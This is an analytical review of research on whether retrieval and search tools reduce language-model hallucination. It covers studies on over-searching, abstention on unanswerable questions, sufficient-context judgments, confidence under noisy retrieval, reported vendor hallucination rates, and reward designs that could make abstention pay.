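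## Whether retrieval on demand reduces hallucination

Most comparisons of adaptive methods with plain retrieval rely on accuracy, which is only an indirect measure of hallucination. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right has an exact match of 60% whether it answers the other 40 falsely or declines to answer them.

The claim that retrieval reduces hallucination can mean that the model gives fewer wrong answers, that it makes fewer statements its passages don't support, or that it abstains more often when no answer exists. A model can improve in one of these ways without improving in the others. A false date copied from a passage is wrong but supported, and Lincoln's birthday recalled after a failed search is right but unsupported. A model that does well on both counts may still answer when it should abstain, for example by naming the winner of a World Cup that hasn't taken place.

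Exact match, F1 and containment count right answers, so a higher score means fewer wrong answers only if the model rarely declines to answer. Citation scores, on which Self-RAG made large gains, measure whether the retrieved passages support the output. FActScore also measures support, but not against the retrieved passages. The usual question sets can't measure abstention when no answer exists, because every question in them has a reference answer. Even Chain-of-Note's "unknown" test used news questions whose answers existed but were unavailable to the model.

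Tests such as SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, are more informative because they count wrong answers and abstentions separately. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports 46% accuracy and a 49% hallucination rate (the share of wrong answers) for an August 2025 version of GPT-5, so the model declined only about 5% of the questions. An October version was right on 44% and wrong on 52%.

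### Searching for answers that do not exist

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues at Apple and Duke University tested whether a search tool makes models worse at declining to answer (*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, 2026). They define "over-searching" as continuing to search when it cannot improve the answer.

They built a set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. They picked the unanswerable ones by hand from existing datasets, then matched them with answerable questions of similar meaning and length. There are three types:

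| Type | Unanswerable | Answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Who won the 2030 World Cup in football? | Where was the last World Cup held? |
| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | How many cubs does a tiger give birth to? |
| Missing context | What is the capital of Georgia? | What is the capital of the country of Georgia? |

Nine models answered every question without search and then with a tool that let them search Wikipedia up to ten times. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, counting one as an abstention if the model said it didn't know, asked for clarification or gave only partial information without committing to an answer. On 100 responses to unanswerable questions, its judgments matched a human annotator's 84% of the time.

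Xie and colleagues also measured cost, with a score they call tokens per correctness (TPC):

cost of a question = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches

TPC = total cost of all questions / number of correct responses

A correct response is a right answer to an answerable question or an abstention on an unanswerable one. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens, reads 1,200 and searches once for each of two questions. Writing counts for 200, reading for 300 and the search for 500, so each question totals 1,000. If the model responds correctly to only one, its TPC is 2,000.

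The weight of 500 looks too low. At the prices it is based on, $5 per 1,000 searches and $0.60 per million tokens written, one search costs as much as about 8,300 tokens, so TPC understates the cost of searching.

The table gives the averages for all nine models and the results for six of them. The first figure in each cell is without search and the second is with it.

| | Right on answerable, % | Declined on unanswerable, % | TPC |
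|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.5 → 71.7 | 53.5 → 47.6 | 176 → 828 |
| o4-mini | 62.5 → 73.2 | 52.3 → 49.2 | 722 → 1,020 |
| Kimi-K2 | 62.2 → 72.5 | 50.0 → 50.5 | 221 → 657 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 62.2 → 72.8 | 53.3 → 51.2 | 1,118 → 1,292 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 → 71.3 | 52.0 → 48.5 | 291 → 751 |
| Hermes 3 3B | 35.0 → 54.2 | 60.8 → 27.5 | 133 → 462 |
| **Average of nine** | 55.5 → 68.8 | 54.7 → 47.7 | 382 → 765 |

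Search raised accuracy on answerable questions by 13.3 points and lowered abstention on unanswerable ones by 7.0 points. Xie and colleagues report these changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative to the scores without search.

The drop in abstention comes largely from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, which fell by 33.3 points. The other eight models fell from 52.7% to 50.2% on average. The printed average of 54.7% without search is slightly too high, since the nine models' scores average 53.6%. For most of these models, the larger problem is that they answered nearly half of the unanswerable questions even without a search tool.

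Models struggled most with questions that lacked context, declining only 27.7% of them without search and 22.0% with it. Xie and colleagues write that search did the most harm on these questions, which is true in relative terms. In percentage points, abstention fell more on questions with a false premise, from 69.6% to 60.7%.

If a right answer and a justified abstention count equally, search is worth having unless about two thirds or more of the questions are unanswerable. That share is probably much lower in ordinary use. But a developer of a medical or legal assistant might consider one invented answer worse than several missing ones, and would then set the limit below two thirds.

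### What makes over-searching worse

Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high mainly increased its TPC, which nearly tripled from 517 to 1,492. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 74.1% to 74.6%, and abstention fell from 46.6% to 45.4%. That fall is too small to mean much, since the same model abstained on 49.2% at its default effort in the main test. OpenAI's deep research version of o4-mini, which always has search on, answered more questions correctly and abstained less than o4-mini or GPT-4o-mini. Its TPC was about 38,900, or 221 times that of GPT-4o-mini without search.

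The number of searches had a clearer effect. When the researchers raised o4-mini's limit from 0 to 19 searches, abstention fell from 52.3% to 46.3%, while accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches. To find how many searches were necessary, they also cut searches short on questions that six models had handled correctly. The models had averaged 0.62 searches per question but needed 0.36.

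Xie and colleagues compared four sources with six of the models. Replacing current Wikipedia with a noisier source, a web crawl without Wikipedia pages, led to wasted searches and multiplied TPC by 3.6, but abstention barely changed, from 50.2% to 50.1%. Live web search gave the best accuracy on answerable questions (72.3%) and the lowest abstention (46.5%), perhaps because the web has an apparent answer to almost any question.

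Earlier turns in a conversation also affected how often the model abstained. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini conversations of one to nine turns that ended with the same question. The model abstained less after a run of answerable questions, and as often as before or slightly more after a run of unanswerable ones. Cost rose with the length of the conversation in every case.

The largest differences came from what the passages contained. On unanswerable questions, six models abstained 16–20% of the time when the only evidence was misleading material that seemed to support an answer, and 89–99% of the time when the only evidence was passages indicating that no answer exists. Such passages made up just 13–22% of what the retriever returned for these questions, since people write less about what is unknown than about what is known.

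These groups formed naturally, so the passages may not explain the whole difference. For example, many pages describe a famous unsolved problem as unsolved, and a model may have already learned this in training. A better test is to add such passages to the collection, which Xie and colleagues tried as one of their remedies.

### Four remedies that need no training

Three of the remedies change the prompt. The first states that abstaining is a valid response, the second gives examples of good abstentions, and the third instructs the model to judge whether a question is answerable before responding. The fourth adds ten artificial passages per question to the collection, each indicating that the question can't be answered. The table gives averages for six models with search.

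| | Right on answerable, % | Declined on unanswerable, % | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 71.4 | 50.2 | 733 |
| Instruction that abstaining is valid | 69.9 | 60.2 | 555 |
| Examples of abstention | 69.6 | 63.4 | 584 |
| Judging answerability first | 69.9 | 61.5 | 664 |
| Added passages | 70.9 | 53.8 | 736 |

The prompts raised abstention by 10 to 13 points and lowered accuracy by less than two. Search had lowered abstention by only about two points for these six models, so a single added instruction more than offset this drop. The added passages raised abstention by only 3.6 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that the retriever ranked these passages too low or that ordinary passages outnumbered them.

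They conclude that none of the remedies fixes a "fundamental inability to search rationally". With the best prompt, the models still answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions. But the models could evidently recognize many such questions when they had a search tool, even though they did not do so by default.

### When the passages are not enough

The retriever can also fail to find an answer that exists. To study this case, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) labelled whether the passages hold enough information for a definite answer in *Sufficient Context*. They call the passages sufficient if a plausible answer follows from them, even if that answer is wrong. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", the passage "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is a Paris in Texas. It would be sufficient if it added that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

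A judge can apply this definition without knowing the correct answer, so a developer can use it on live questions. Given instructions and one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases, compared with 81% for checking whether the reference answer appears in the text. It labeled the passages supplied with MuSiQue's questions insufficient 55.4% of the time.

Adding passages made models abstain less overall. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% of the questions without passages and 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, since a model should stop declining once it has the answer, and declining every question isn't good judgment.

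When the retrieved passages lacked enough information to answer the question, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, and Google's smaller Gemma 27B did this most often. Claude declined more often than GPT-4o and Gemini but also got fewer questions right. Even with sufficient passages, models were usually more likely to answer wrongly than to abstain, so better search alone would not remove the problem.

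If a system refused to answer whenever the judge found the passages insufficient, it would lose many correct answers, because the models answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Some of these answers came entirely from training, some combined the passages with one missing fact learned in training, and some were correct guesses on yes-or-no questions.

Joren and colleagues therefore combine two signals, the sufficiency label and the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. A logistic regression combines them into a single score, and the system withholds the answer if the score is below a threshold. With a lower threshold, the system answers more questions, but a larger share of its answers are wrong. To save computation, a smaller judge model assigns the label, and it was 88% accurate.

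Adding the sufficiency label to the model's confidence raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10 points in the better cases, compared with using confidence alone. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA, the gain was just over 5 points when the system answered about 70% of the questions, or three to four more correct answers per 100 questions asked. For Gemma on MuSiQue there was no gain, and the label's weight in the regression was zero.

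### Confidence under noisy retrieval

Any remedy that relies on a model's confidence works only if that confidence falls when retrieval goes wrong. Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *URAG* with Llama 3.1 8B on eight datasets, all in multiple-choice form. They measured confidence by counting the options the model could not rule out.

Under the simpler of the two rules, the software uses questions with known answers to choose a probability threshold that the right option reaches about 90% of the time. For a new question, it keeps every option that reaches the threshold, and a smaller set means more confidence. If the threshold is 0.2 and the model gives three options probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the software keeps the first two.

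The researchers then added ten irrelevant passages to the ten the retriever had returned. On DialFact, which asks whether evidence supports claims from conversations, plain retrieval had raised accuracy from 47% to 72%, but adding the irrelevant passages brought it back to 47%. The average set held 2.55 options without retrieval and 2.36 with the irrelevant passages added, so the model was more confident than it was without retrieval but no more accurate.

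That difference is modest, and the sets without retrieval also contained the right answer slightly more often (93% against 90%), which would make them larger anyway. On a dataset about changes to computer code, the noise lowered accuracy from 76% to 22%, and the average set grew from 2.46 options to 4.47, as it should when accuracy falls. On a third dataset, where the model did well without retrieval, the noise made almost no difference.

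The model was prompted to use only the context, and DialFact offers "Not enough information" as an option, so some of the accuracy lost on DialFact may reflect unwarranted caution rather than false claims.

Self-RAG was the only method in the benchmark that decides whether to retrieve, and it handled added noise no better than the other methods. On DialFact, the researchers' version fell from 68% to 39% when they added the noise, below the 47% that Llama scored without retrieval.

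Confidence was also a poor guide on HealthVer, a dataset of health claims. With plain retrieval, the average set held 2.59 options on questions the model had answered correctly unaided and 2.69 on the others, although accuracy was 88% on the first group and 27% on the second.

### Developers' figures with search on and off

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported its models' hallucination rates with browsing enabled and with browsing disabled. The tests were FActScore's biographies and two sets of LongFact prompts, which ask for long factual answers about concepts and about particular things.

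| Hallucination rate, % | LongFact-Concepts | LongFact-Objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking, search off | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking, search on | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| o3, search off | 5.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |
| o3, search on | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.7 |

Search lowered the rate in every comparison, and lowered it most for o3's biographies. These tests favor search, because a person with a Wikipedia page is easy to look up and FActScore was designed to check claims against Wikipedia. Real requests are harder, and on ChatGPT traffic with browsing enabled, OpenAI found at least one major incorrect claim in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses and 22.0% of o3's.

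Search probably cut the hallucination rate of GPT-5.2 Thinking, released in December 2025, roughly in half. *GPT‑5.2* (stephenvantran, 2025) relays an average rate of 10.9% from OpenAI's documentation and notes that the rate is lower with browsing. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows* reports that 5.8% of the model's responses had a major error, on prompts designed to resemble ChatGPT conversations. The 5.8% was probably measured with search on, because it is 34% below the 8.8% that Aigazine gives for GPT-5.1 Thinking, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports a similar drop of 30% between the two models with a search tool enabled.

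OpenAI has been less specific about its newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged for containing errors, but it does not compare Astra with search on and off. Two Stanford researchers quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) said the card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

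All of these figures measure false claims, not whether the retrieved passages supported what the models wrote or whether the models abstained when no answer existed. Search may not help every developer's models, since Amani and colleagues found that it slightly lowered the factuality of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Can a model learn to search and still abstain?

Supporters of search training can reply that over-searching comes from badly chosen rewards, and that a model could learn to search and still abstain. Search-R1 gives a reward of 0 for both a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance, so guessing can raise the reward but never lower it. If a right answer instead earned 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, a guess with probability p of being right would earn p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. The model would then do better to abstain whenever p was below one half.

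Penalties for needless searches, such as SAAS's, don't have this effect, because they reduce the reward only for correct answers. The training questions would also have to change, because a model trained only on questions with known answers is never given one for which abstaining is the best possible response.

Several results support the reply. Xie and colleagues raised abstention by more than 10 points with prompts alone, so training would only have to make an existing behavior more consistent. Chain-of-Note's training made a model decline to answer more often without lowering its exact-match score. OpenAI also tested its models on tasks that need search when the search tool is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the problem ten times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra. Admitting that a tool is unavailable is easier than recognizing that a question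 has no answer, but it is a related kind of honesty.

A system can also return several possible answers instead of choosing one or abstaining. *Entropic Claim Resolution* (Di Gioia, 2026) proposes a method that lists the competing answers and checks retrieved claims one at a time. It gives a single answer only if the entropy over the candidates falls to a threshold, such as 0.3 bits, and the checked claims don't contradict each other. With two candidates, a threshold of 0.3 bits means one of them must reach a probability of about 95%. If either condition fails, the system returns all the candidates with their probabilities, which suits conflicting sources better than "I don't know".

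The main evidence against the reply comes from Joren and colleagues, who fine-tuned open models on examples in which "I don't know" replaced some of the original answers. In many cases the models then answered more questions correctly, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Mistral's model could learn to abstain more, but it then gave fewer right answers. These models learned from fixed examples and did not run their own searches, so the result doesn't rule out success with a better reward. Because of this result, Joren and colleagues prefer to leave the model unchanged and decide afterwards whether to show its answer. That step can withhold a good answer, but it cannot make the model write a worse one.
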